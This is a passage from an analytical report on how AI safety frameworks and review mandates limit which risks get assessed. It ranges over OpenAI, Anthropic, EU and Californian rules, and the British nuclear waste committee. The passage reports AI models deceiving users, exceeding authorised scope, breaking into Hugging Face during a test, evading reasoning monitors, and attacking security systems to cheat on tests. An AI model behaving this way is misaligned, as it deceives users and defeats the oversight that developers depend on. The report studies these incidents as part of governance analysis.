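Because a risk has to meet all five criteria, a company can leave a very serious one off its list for failing just one of them. Each criterion still has a sensible purpose. For example, evaluators can't test for a danger nobody can measure, and a company that tracked every possible harm would have less time to work on pandemics.

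OpenAI, for example, moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked list to a list of research subjects, though hardly anyone would doubt that a nuclear explosion would cause severe and irremediable harm. It did so partly because the risks are hard to measure, since nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. It also pointed to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material.

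Slow harms are less likely to meet the final criterion, that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Suppose that AI tools help criminals steal $40 billion a year. After ten years the losses reach $400 billion, which is severe by OpenAI's definition because it sets no time limit. But banks and police would have had ten years to respond, so the harm is neither instantaneous nor clearly irremediable. The criterion depends on whether feasible remedies exist, not on whether anyone will use them.

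The best defence of this criterion is that testing before release is most valuable when people cannot correct a mistake afterwards. If a harm builds up slowly, a company can watch for it and change the product. This works less well when the cause is hard to identify or people come to depend on the product, because the harm becomes harder to remedy while people are still arguing about whether it exists.

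A company can drop a hazard from its list and still address it in other ways. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through usage rules, investigations of misuse and support for legislation, because many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Evaluators could still find that a model was dangerously persuasive, but that finding no longer had a consequence under the framework, because persuasion had lost the threshold that could hold up a release.

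The research list also includes a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help, long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, and undermining safeguards, which covers deception. OpenAI promises to study these subjects and share summaries where feasible. Evidence that a model undermines its safeguards bears directly on the safety case only if the model has also reached High or Critical in a tracked category. Under this text, a model that often deceived its users but was poor at hacking, biology and AI research would not need a safety case.

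### Do people notice what a list leaves out?

A short list would do less harm if readers and evaluators allowed for the missing items. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people do this. A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to organise the ways something can fail. The psychologists gave participants a tree of reasons a car might not start, with six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems", and asked them to estimate the share of starting failures that belonged to each branch.

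One group of 93 people saw the full tree. Two other groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees with three branches removed. Anyone who noticed the gaps should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems".

| Branch | Full tree | First short tree | Second short tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | Removed |
| Starting system | 20% | Removed | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | Removed |
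| Ignition system | 14% | Removed | 34% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | Removed |
| Vandalism and mischief | 5% | Removed | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 8% | 47% | 61% |

With the first short tree, the estimate for other problems should have risen by 39 percentage points, but it rose by only about 6. People mostly spread the share that belonged to the missing causes over the branches they could still see. Professional mechanics did somewhat better, but they still put only 22% under other problems, when the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44%.

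In *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, Hirt and Castellan (1988) suggested that participants may instead have stretched the remaining branches to cover the missing causes, for instance by counting a faulty starter as a battery problem. Participants would then have been less forgetful than they appeared. An evaluator can stretch a hazard list in the same way by treating a model's dishonesty as a cybersecurity problem, but the evaluation then covers dishonesty only in models that are good at hacking.

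The experiment is a reasonable analogy for a company framework, but the tasks differ. Safety evaluators work on their lists for months, and outside critics quickly point out omissions. But everyone knows that cars have ignition systems, whereas some of the dangers of a new AI system may be unfamiliar to everyone. The list shown to participants also included a line for other problems, which a framework need not have.

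### The European code and the Californian law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess their most capable models for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also search in a structured way for other systemic risks, considering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

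Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The duty to search allows a review to reach more conclusions, because the company must look for dangers that the drafters missed. But the company still judges whether what it finds counts as a systemic risk, and a reluctant one could treat the search as a formality, much as the Swedish commissions treated their standing instructions.

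California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

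The legal threshold is much lower than OpenAI's "thousands" of casualties or "hundreds of billions" of dollars, but the words "single incident" exclude harm that accumulates. The hypothetical cases below show how much the three definitions differ.

| Harm | OpenAI's criteria | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a model's expert help to make a pathogen that kills 500 people | Tracked category, but below the definition of severe | Covered | Named |
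| An AI agent causes $5 billion of property damage in a cyberattack without oversight | Tracked category, but below the definition of severe | Covered | Named |
| A manipulation campaign changes an election result | Not tracked | Not covered | Named |
| Doctors lose skills over ten years and 3,000 patients die | Probably fails, as slow and remediable | Not covered | Not named, but within the areas to search |

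A company under several mandates has to assess everything that any one of them requires. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for the European and Californian rules, with sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control. A hazard close to the one the company had removed in 2025 came back a year later, apparently because an outside body had put it on a list. This is some of the clearest evidence that who writes a hazard list affects what a company examines.

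### "Observed", "expected" and "cannot rule out"

Once a hazard is on the list, the evaluators need to know how much evidence they need before treating a threshold as crossed. Suppose a framework requires new safeguards when AI doubles the pace of a company's research. The current model has raised the pace by a factor of 1.5. Staff think there is a 60% chance that the next model will make no difference and a 40% chance that it will raise the factor to 3.

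If the framework refers to the observed pace, the threshold is not met. If it refers to the expected pace, the answer depends on what "expected" means. The most likely outcome, 1.5, is below the threshold, but the average, 2.1 (0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 3), is above it. If the company had to act unless it could rule out a doubling, it would have to act at once. Honest analysts with the same evidence would reach different findings solely because of the framework's wording.

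Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies if the acceleration is observed or expected. On 10 November 2026, the company stated in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". If the policy had said only "observed", Anthropic could have reported that day that it had not met the threshold.

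Five days earlier METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. In a separate review that month, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

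METR based its estimate on past progress, so some acceleration had arguably been observed already. The two statements are still compatible, because well-specified tasks are only part of research, and faster progress on them need not speed up research as a whole by as much. Outsiders can't easily judge which description is better, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

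OpenAI's threshold for Critical self-improvement includes a "leading indicator", which is an AI agent that does research better than any human. It also includes a "lagging indicator", which is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. If OpenAI relied on the lagging indicator and waited 16 weeks to be sure, it would build about four generations of models before confirming the danger. It could act sooner on the leading indicator, but would have to decide what counts as superhuman research.

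OpenAI used a more cautious standard for cyberattacks in August 2026, while developing a model called Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities", and it imposed extra controls on that basis. By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the controls by 25 days. The drawback of a "cannot rule out" standard is that a company will sometimes slow down for a danger that further tests would have ruled out.

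### Marginal risk

Companies also have to decide what to compare a model with. Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to what existing systems and tools make possible. If a web search gives the same instructions as a chatbot, the chatbot's marginal risk is low even if the instructions are dangerous. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a company deciding alone, since withholding a model achieves little if criminals already have an equivalent.

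Comparing a new model with what already exists is difficult because that baseline keeps changing. Suppose that in 2021 there was a 1% chance each year of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. Five companies release models in turn, and each raises the chance by one percentage point. Every company follows the rule that a release may add no more than two points.

| Release | Annual chance afterwards | Added since the last release | Added since 2021 |
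|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second | 3% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Third | 4% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Fourth | 5% | 1 point | 4 points |
| Fifth | 6% | 1 point | 5 points |

All five releases pass when each is compared with the one before it. Each evaluator correctly reports a small increase, but together the increases raise expected deaths from 1,000 to 6,000 a year. If the companies instead compared each release with the 2021 level, the third would fail and the chance would stay at 3%.

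Marginal reasoning can leave a large risk attributed to no company. For example, two companies might each have a model that alone would raise the chance of a given harm from 1% to 6%, while releasing both would raise it no further. If each company expects the other to release its model, each can truthfully say that its own release adds no risk, even though the two releases together add five percentage points. A regulator could ask about the combined effect, but neither company's evaluators have been told to assess it.

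OpenAI uses both kinds of comparison. To test whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons, evaluators compare it with the tools available in 2021, so other companies' later releases do not affect the result. But when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. Those releases can therefore change how much protection OpenAI thinks a dangerous model needs.

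A fixed baseline can make it hard to judge a single release. By 2030, a comparison with 2021 may not show much about the effect of one more release, because most of the added risk will come from models that are already released and cannot be withdrawn. An evaluator could report both the risk added by the new model, to help the company make its decision, and the total added since 2021, so that a government can see how much the industry has changed the danger.

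### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI goes further and says it may lower its own requirements in an area where another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

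These conditions do limit OpenAI, but they can still permit a large reduction in safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 50, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stop only 60 and still be more protective than the rival. It could argue that overall risk had hardly changed, because determined criminals would use the rival's model anyway. If other companies adopted the same rule, the least careful developer would set the level that all the others had to beat.

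The clause was part of the April 2025 update. According to Fortune (2025), some experts praised the update's clearer risk categories and its attention to emerging threats such as self-replicating models, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, were worried.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. From 2024 a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures, because the risk Anthropic added would then be small. When version 3.0 came out in February 2026, Time reported that Anthropic had dropped the pledge to pause and would instead delay development if its leaders thought both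 that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Under a promise of that kind, a company in second place has no duty to delay, however dangerous its model is. Its evaluators could still recommend delay, but they could not base that recommendation on the promise. Anthropic reasoned that a careful developer that stops alone may leave AI development to less careful ones. That is a serious argument, but any developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can use it. The current version keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors and opens with recommendations for the whole industry.

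METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in the policies of eight of 12 companies. The exceptions were Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI.

### What OpenAI's framework obliges it to do

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), Coggins and colleagues examined how far the framework's text binds OpenAI. They used affordance analysis, a method for describing what an object makes people do or merely lets them do. They classified the framework's provisions by strength, for instance by whether OpenAI demands, requests, encourages or allows a practice.

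The researchers called the framework "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and concluded that it requests evaluation of "a small minority" of AI risks and demands evaluation of none. It guarantees no resources, independence or time for evaluations. It also allows the chief executive to release systems with more dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers do so. It requests, but does not demand, that a board committee hold the chief executive to account.

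The document supports much of this. The chief executive or a designated deputy appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members, makes the final decision and may act without the group. The board may reverse a decision "where necessary", but the document does not require it to review any. OpenAI promises outside testing only if it thinks a release warrants testing and suitable testers are available.

Another finding has a weaker basis. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework encourages the release of systems with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, and cite a model rated Medium for persuasion. The 2025 version dropped the word "Medium" and stopped tracking persuasion, so the example applies to the earlier version. They are right that the framework requires no special safeguards for a model below the High threshold. But a company has to set a threshold somewhere, and allowing the release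 of less dangerous models is not much of a fault unless the threshold is too high.

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with the framework it publishes under the law can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For OpenAI, this presumably applies to the governance framework it wrote to meet that requirement. A million dollars is a small sum for such a company, but a court case would also bring publicity and force it to defend its conduct. Because the law requires companies to follow their frameworks but doesn't set how demanding those frameworks must be, it also gives them a reason to promise less.

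### GPT-6.1 Astra: a decision not to release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the Astra model it had released earlier that month. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reported that the company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. OpenAI therefore decided not to release a product that was almost ready to sell, even though its published framework guaranteed so little.

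Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond users' requests without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done. Beaumont (2026) added in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

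None of these reports identifies the rule that Jain applied. Deception was only a research subject in the April 2025 framework, so the hazard list does not directly explain the decision. The decision more plausibly followed from the cybersecurity threshold. The first Astra had reached the Critical level, and its successor was presumably at least as capable. A model at that level needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour as well as against malicious users.

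But even that part of the 2025 text did not require a well-behaved model. OpenAI listed five kinds of evidence that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, including good values, obedience to instructions and reliable oversight, and said "one or more" of them could be enough. OpenAI could therefore have released a somewhat deceptive model if it was confident that its monitors would catch any dangerous action.

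OpenAI changed that standard in the summer, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. The danger fell outside the work that staff thought risky enough to monitor, much as a fault tree can omit a cause of failure.

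On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It said its new approach "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Two weeks later, OpenAI set "a very high standard for alignment" for models with Astra's cyber capabilities, with monitoring as a second layer of defence. Under the 2025 text, good behaviour had been one of several ways to make the case for safety, but OpenAI now expected both good behaviour and monitoring.

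OpenAI had reason not to rely on monitoring alone, because it had reported in its system card for the first Astra that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, at least when testers told them to try. The first Astra did well on the new alignment tests. In one, evaluators gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted this in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while the first Astra never did. GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse than the first Astra on the kind of behaviour these tests were meant to protect.

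Most likely, therefore, the new alignment standard stopped the release, and OpenAI had not yet written this standard into its framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the decision, OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *GPT-6 Astra Crosses a New Capability Threshold* (2026), the first Astra had already needed to pass an alignment evaluation that could block its use inside the company. The April 2025 text contains no such requirement. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* included alignment testing among the steps for internal deployment.

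The decision is evidence that a company's evaluators can reach an unwelcome conclusion. It also supports one of Coggins and colleagues' main points, because the outcome seems to have depended more on what OpenAI's leaders wanted than on what the published text required. Other motives may have contributed. Beaumont noted that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, while their companies faced new pressure over the misuse of their models.

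A company that writes its own mandate can correct it much faster than the Pensions Commission could get ministers to change its mandate. OpenAI raised its standard within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, without anyone's permission, and it could lower the standard just as quickly. Outsiders would struggle to notice a lower standard, because they know that GPT-6.1 Astra failed but not what score it needed to pass.

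## Open-question mandates and the case for narrow ones

OpenAI could rewrite its own testing rules within weeks, but most reviewers work under terms that somebody else wrote. A commissioner could write wider terms at the start so that reviewers don't have to ask for changes. The widest kind is an open-question mandate, which lets the reviewers determine the goal, the hazards and the options, including doing nothing or stopping.

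Few real mandates are that open. Even a body that is free to choose all three may fail to reach a conclusion if it can't get the evidence or has no way to state the result. A mandate can therefore be open or closed in five separate respects: those three choices, access to evidence, and the means to state a result.

| Mandate | Goal | Hazards | Options | Evidence | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
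| British AI plan, 2024 | Closed: capture the opportunities of AI | None named | Ways to build the sector and adopt AI | Open | A plan |
| UN scientific panel on AI, 2025 | Open | Open, except military ones | Open | Existing research only | No prescriptions |
| Canadian People's Consultation, 2026 | Open | Open | Open, including not adopting AI | Whatever people submitted | Nobody had to reach a conclusion |
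| British radioactive waste committee, 2003 | Closed: a safe long-term solution | Open | Open, but no choice of site | Existing research and small new studies | Must recommend |

The Canadian consultation had the most open question of the four, and it was the only one that ended without a joint conclusion.

### Does "assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI" allow "stop"?

This instruction, which is close to the UN Panel's, looks completely open because it sets no goal and lists no hazards. Whether it allows members to conclude that companies should stop developing more capable systems depends on the form of that conclusion.

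Members could find that the risks of continuing outweigh the benefits, since that is an assessment of risks and opportunities. They could also state that keeping the risk below a certain level would require a halt, but they would need to compare courses of action to support that claim, and the instruction mentions none. An output rule like the UN Panel's would stop them from recommending a halt.

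So the wording allows members to conclude that AI development should stop, but doesn't require them to consider it. They can describe the effects of AI for years without estimating what would happen if governments halted development. A commissioner who wanted that estimate could ask for the opportunities, risks and impacts of continuing, slowing and halting development.

### The British committee on radioactive waste

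The fullest example of an open set of options comes from nuclear policy. In 1997 the British government refused permission for an underground laboratory near Sellafield, a nuclear site in Cumbria. The laboratory was meant to be the first step towards a repository for radioactive waste. According to Warren and Morley's *Stakeholder Involvement in Radioactive Waste Management in the UK*, the inspector at the public inquiry thought the developer, Nirex, needed to know more about the geology. People also distrusted Nirex because it had chosen the site largely in secret. The refusal left the government with no plan for its most dangerous waste.

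Ministers decided to start again, and in 2003 they appointed the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM). Under its terms of reference, printed in Hansard's *HC Deb 26 March 2003 vol 402 cc228-33W* (2003), the committee had to identify the best "option, or combination of options" for waste that had no long-term plan. The solution had to protect people and the environment and inspire public confidence. The committee could not consider particular sites, but it could advise on whether local communities should have a veto.

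The chair, the economist Gordon MacKerron, told a parliamentary committee that the terms required his members to start from "a blank sheet of paper". That phrase is not in the terms, which required members to identify unrealistic options as early as possible. The members chose a broad reading, and the environment minister supported it, saying there were no restrictions on the options they could look at.

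CoRWM's final report, *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006), explains how members narrowed the choice. They listed 15 options, including burying the waste in ice sheets and sending it into the Sun. They removed four that were treatments, such as melting contaminated metal to reduce its volume, because these would still leave waste to manage. They then split storage into interim storage and storage forever, which brought the total to 12.

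They judged these 12 options against ten pass-or-fail criteria. An option could fail because it broke a treaty, or because it put more risk on future generations than on the generation that had benefited. After a public consultation, members added the tenth criterion, that Britain should not do abroad what it could do at home. Eight options failed, seven of them by unanimous agreement. Two members dissented over the eighth, disposal beneath the seabed.

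Four options remained:

- long-term interim storage;
- geological disposal, which means burying the waste 200 to 1,000 metres down with no intention of retrieving it;
- phased geological disposal, in which the repository stays open for up to 300 years or more;
- disposal near the surface, for some waste from dismantled reactors.

The members divided these into 14 variants. Specialists scored the variants on criteria such as safety, security and cost, and members of the public helped decide how much each criterion should count. CoRWM also compared the options as a whole, in case the scoring had left something out.

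In July 2006 the committee recommended geological disposal, with secure storage in the meantime. It also recommended that only willing communities host a repository, and that they have the right to withdraw up to an agreed point. The review had taken two years and eight months. Writing in Nuclear Engineering International, the engineer John Large, a critic of the committee, put its budget at £4,887,000.

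### The complaint that it reopened settled questions

The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Radioactive Waste Management* (2004) criticised the mandate while CoRWM was still at work. The peers called the terms "dauntingly broad" and said they were "astonished" that CoRWM had to start from nothing. They had recommended an underground repository in 1999, and several other bodies had since broadly agreed. They thought ministers should have told CoRWM to concentrate on the different kinds of underground repository.

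Much of this criticism was fair. The government had already ruled out five of the eight options that CoRWM eliminated: disposal at sea, under the seabed, in ice sheets, in space and in subduction zones, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides beneath another. MacKerron replied that his members were spending little on options they expected to drop, but every option still took up time in their meetings and consultations.

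But the experts had not settled everything, since the bodies the peers cited favoured underground "storage or disposal", and choosing between them was a large part of CoRWM's task. Its members eventually agreed that closing the repository early was better than leaving it open for centuries. They did not agree on whether a host community should be able to choose otherwise, and left that question to public debate. A narrower mandate might have given them more time to work on it.

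### What did openness achieve if the answer was the expected one?

New Scientist's *Bury your nuclear waste, UK advised* (2006) pointed out that British governments had already rejected burial three times in 30 years. A review can still be worth paying for, even if such checks usually confirm what people expected.

If there were a 10% chance that burial was the wrong choice, and that mistake would waste £5 billion, the expected loss would be £500 million. A review that would catch only one such mistake in ten would be worth £50 million, ten times what CoRWM cost. If the chance of a mistake were only 1%, the same review would be worth £5 million, roughly CoRWM's budget, and any costly delay would make it worth less than its total cost. The peers' objection therefore depends on how confident experts could justifiably be in 2003 that burial was right.

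The open mandate also made CoRWM's choice of burial evidence that burial was better than long-term storage, because storage was on the shortlist and CoRWM could have recommended it. If ministers had asked only which kind of repository to build, the answer would have provided no such evidence. The strength of this evidence is uncertain, because the studies behind it were small. The Royal Society's *CoRWM* (2006) welcomed the draft's choice of geological disposal but expressed hope that the final report would give a more detailed scientific rationale.

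The review was also supposed to win public trust. Nearly everyone who responded to the draft recommendations supported them, according to CoRWM, and the government accepted most of them within three months. But *Learning to listen* (Mackerron and Berkhout, 2009) describes 50 years of British nuclear waste policy as a search for legitimacy that made little progress towards the safe long-term care of the waste.

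Their description still fits. In 2004 MacKerron thought waste might start to go underground in about 2025 if things went well. Cooper (2026) reports in *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* that the present estimate is the 2050s, at a cost of £20 billion to £53 billion. The government has no site, and west Cumbria is the only area still under consideration. Three other areas dropped out after local opposition, according to nuclear-news' *Special investigation* (2026). In one sense the policy is working as CoRWM intended, because its members wanted communities to be able to refuse.

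Sweden chose a site in 2009 and has been building its repository since 2025. When British committee members visited this September, their hosts told them that the Swedish industry had also needed to learn that "you can't just turn up with a digger" (CoRWM, 2026). Sweden had kept its programme going more or less continuously for decades without starting again, which suggests that a country can win a community's consent without reopening the national choice of method. Britain may have needed to reopen that choice because Nirex had lost people's trust, but considering a wide range of options did not by itself persuade anyone to live near a repository.

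### The case for narrow mandates

Defenders of narrow mandates can argue that a question has to be answerable, that reviews have deadlines, that governments shelve broad reports, and that an open remit lets the members choose the question. CoRWM's experience gives some support to each claim.

A broad question can spread the evidence too thinly to answer any part of it well. Large counted about 45 technical tasks by early 2005, each averaging five to seven days of a consultant's time. That is a total of 225 to 315 days, or little more than a year's work for one person, on subjects from terrorism to space disposal. CoRWM's external evaluator called the reports on the long-listed options "fairly basic", though adequate for their purpose.

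That purpose was to find out which options to drop, which takes much less evidence than ranking them. For example, the danger of a failed launch is enough to rule out firing waste into the Sun, without a detailed cost estimate. A body can therefore start with many options and still end with an answerable question, provided it cuts the list early and saves most of its budget for what remains. CoRWM did not agree a provisional shortlist until February 2005, more than a year after it started.

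CoRWM also had trouble with its deadline. Ministers wanted a report by the end of 2005, the members asked for November 2006, and they settled on July 2006. To meet that date, CoRWM cut its programme from five phases to four. Warren and Morley say it had spent most of its first year considering how to involve the public, and Large reports that it abandoned one method after spending at least £80,000 on trials. A body with four months would not have time for this. But even if the whole review was unnecessary, it accounts for less than three years of a delay that is now approaching three decades.

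The evidence that broad reports get shelved is weaker. The government quickly accepted most of CoRWM's recommendations, and the Pensions Commission succeeded after widening its question. Narrow reviews such as the British AI plan get accepted too, so these few cases don't show that breadth makes much difference. Acceptance is also a poor measure of success, since the repository CoRWM recommended still has no site after 20 years.

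The argument about who chooses the question is the hardest to answer, because the members' interests and skills matter more under an open remit. The House of Lords committee had "no confidence" in CoRWM's ability to understand the science of some disposal options, and thought it gave too much attention to decision-making methods. If ministers had appointed more geologists, they might have got a different review under the same terms. The UN Panel's unexplained choice of topics raises the same problem.

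But someone also has to choose the question under a narrow mandate, often a civil servant whose reasons nobody publishes. CoRWM consulted on its draft list, published its criteria and gave its reasons for rejecting each option, so readers could check how its members had used their freedom. An open remit without such a record would deserve the criticism much more.

These arguments favour a narrow mandate when people have already compared the main options and the remaining disagreement is about details. They are much weaker for advanced AI, where no official review has compared continuing with slowing or halting, as CoRWM compared storage with burial. They still show that such a comparison would need a short list of options, a proper budget and a duty to reach a conclusion.

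### Designs in between

A commissioner can also get some of the benefits of openness without giving up control by holding a scoping stage before settling the final terms. The terms for the UK's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) advised it to spend about a year proposing which wastes, options and criteria to consider, and required it to agree its work programme with ministers. A scoping stage lets experts point out a missing option before the main work begins. It also gives ministers a chance to remove an unwelcome one, so the body should publish its proposals before ministers reply. A four-month review of AI in hospitals might spend its first two weeks on scoping.

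Another design requires every review to assess "do nothing", as American environmental law does. The meaning of "do nothing" depends on what is already happening. In a review of whether hospitals should buy an AI tool, it means managing without the tool, but in a review of how to regulate AI companies, it means letting them carry on. A mandate on advanced AI that required only a "do nothing" option could therefore leave out "stop", so the mandate would have to name that option separately.

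A duty to report what the review left out would add even less work. The members of the hospital review could write, "We did not consider whether hospitals should wait, because the minister asked how to speed up adoption." Readers would then know that the members had not rejected waiting, and a parliamentary committee could take up the question. For each omission, the report should also give the reason and the work needed to fill the gap, though it can't list dangers that nobody thought of.

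The commissioner and the assessors can also negotiate the question under rules that apply to every request. The European Union's general food law of 2002 gives this right to the European Food Safety Authority, which assesses risks in food. If a request from the European Commission, the European Parliament or a member state is unclear, the authority may propose changes in consultation with whoever sent it, or refuse it and explain why. It can also begin an assessment on its own initiative. Its staff can therefore challenge a question as part of their ordinary work, without the exceptional standing that the members of the Pensions Commission needed.

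The authority can negotiate over hazards and evidence much more easily than over the goal of a policy, because it assesses risks while the Commission and the member states decide what to allow. A similar right to negotiate would still help a safety institute whose charter directs it mainly towards weapons and hacking. If a minister asked for a test of a model's hacking skills, the institute's staff could propose adding a test for loss of control. If both sides had to publish the exchange, readers would know when the minister had refused.

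## Do open-question mandates produce different risk assessments?

Supporters of open mandates assume that a review body given a wider question will reach different conclusions about risk. That assumption is hard to test because commissioners who write different mandates usually also appoint different people, who then read different evidence.

A clean test would change only the mandate. For example, a researcher could randomly divide 60 experts into 12 panels of five and give every panel the same file of studies on one AI tool for hospitals. Six panels would advise on how hospitals can adopt the tool safely, and the other six on whether hospitals should use it at all. Each expert would then privately estimate the chance of the same few harms.

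The researcher could then compare which risks the panels covered and how large the experts thought a given risk was. The two need separate measurements, because a panel can leave a risk out of its report without thinking it small. The test would also need a fair number of panels, because members of a panel influence each other. Two panels of 30 would produce only two independent reports, and any difference between them could be chance.

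Researchers should look for a test like this, perhaps first in medicine and environmental regulation, where governments have commissioned assessments for much longer than for AI. If they find none, they should run one. The nearest substitutes are survey experiments, which randomly vary the wording of a question but leave out the panel, the deadline and the commissioner.

### Two descriptions of almost the same milestone

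In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which first appeared in January 2024 and was published in a journal in October 2025. They gave random subsets of the researchers different versions of many questions.

In one version of a survey, 1,714 researchers forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In another, 774 forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups forecast what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first milestone by 2047 and of the second only by 2116. These dates should have been close, because a machine that can do every task can presumably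 do every job.

AI Impacts had found a similar gap in its earlier surveys:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap appeared three times, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it, and the two versions of the question differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the task version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupation version, people made automation forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well lead people to give a later date.

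The survey also contains a cleaner comparison, in which only the form of the answer changed. Half the researchers gave the number of years until the chance of a milestone reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, while the second group's answers implied the same chance within 34 years, twice as long.

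Wording does not always matter this much. When the survey asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, half the respondents saw a definition with an extra example about bias. The example made no difference to the results, and 70% of all respondents wanted society to prioritise this research more.

A commissioner who wants to create a particular impression can also choose which answer to publicise. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that people had reported the forecasts for tasks far more widely than those for occupations. The task forecasts give an earlier date, which makes a better headline, though the occupation forecasts also rest on a smaller sample.

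These dates are evidence of how a question's wording affects the answers, but they are a poor guide to what will happen. They record what researchers believed in October 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Early this year, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treated them as the latest results from a large expert survey.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran it again in 2024, but in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025) she listed the new results as "coming soon". A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gave its whole panel one definition of artificial general intelligence, limited to non-physical work, so it doesn't repeat the comparison and can't show how much the definition mattered. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the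 panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all.

### Four questions about extinction

The AI Impacts survey also varied its questions about human extinction. Each respondent received one of the first three questions in this table, and nearly everyone received the fourth.

| What the question asked for | People | Median answer | Share who gave at least 10% |
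|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that this happens because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
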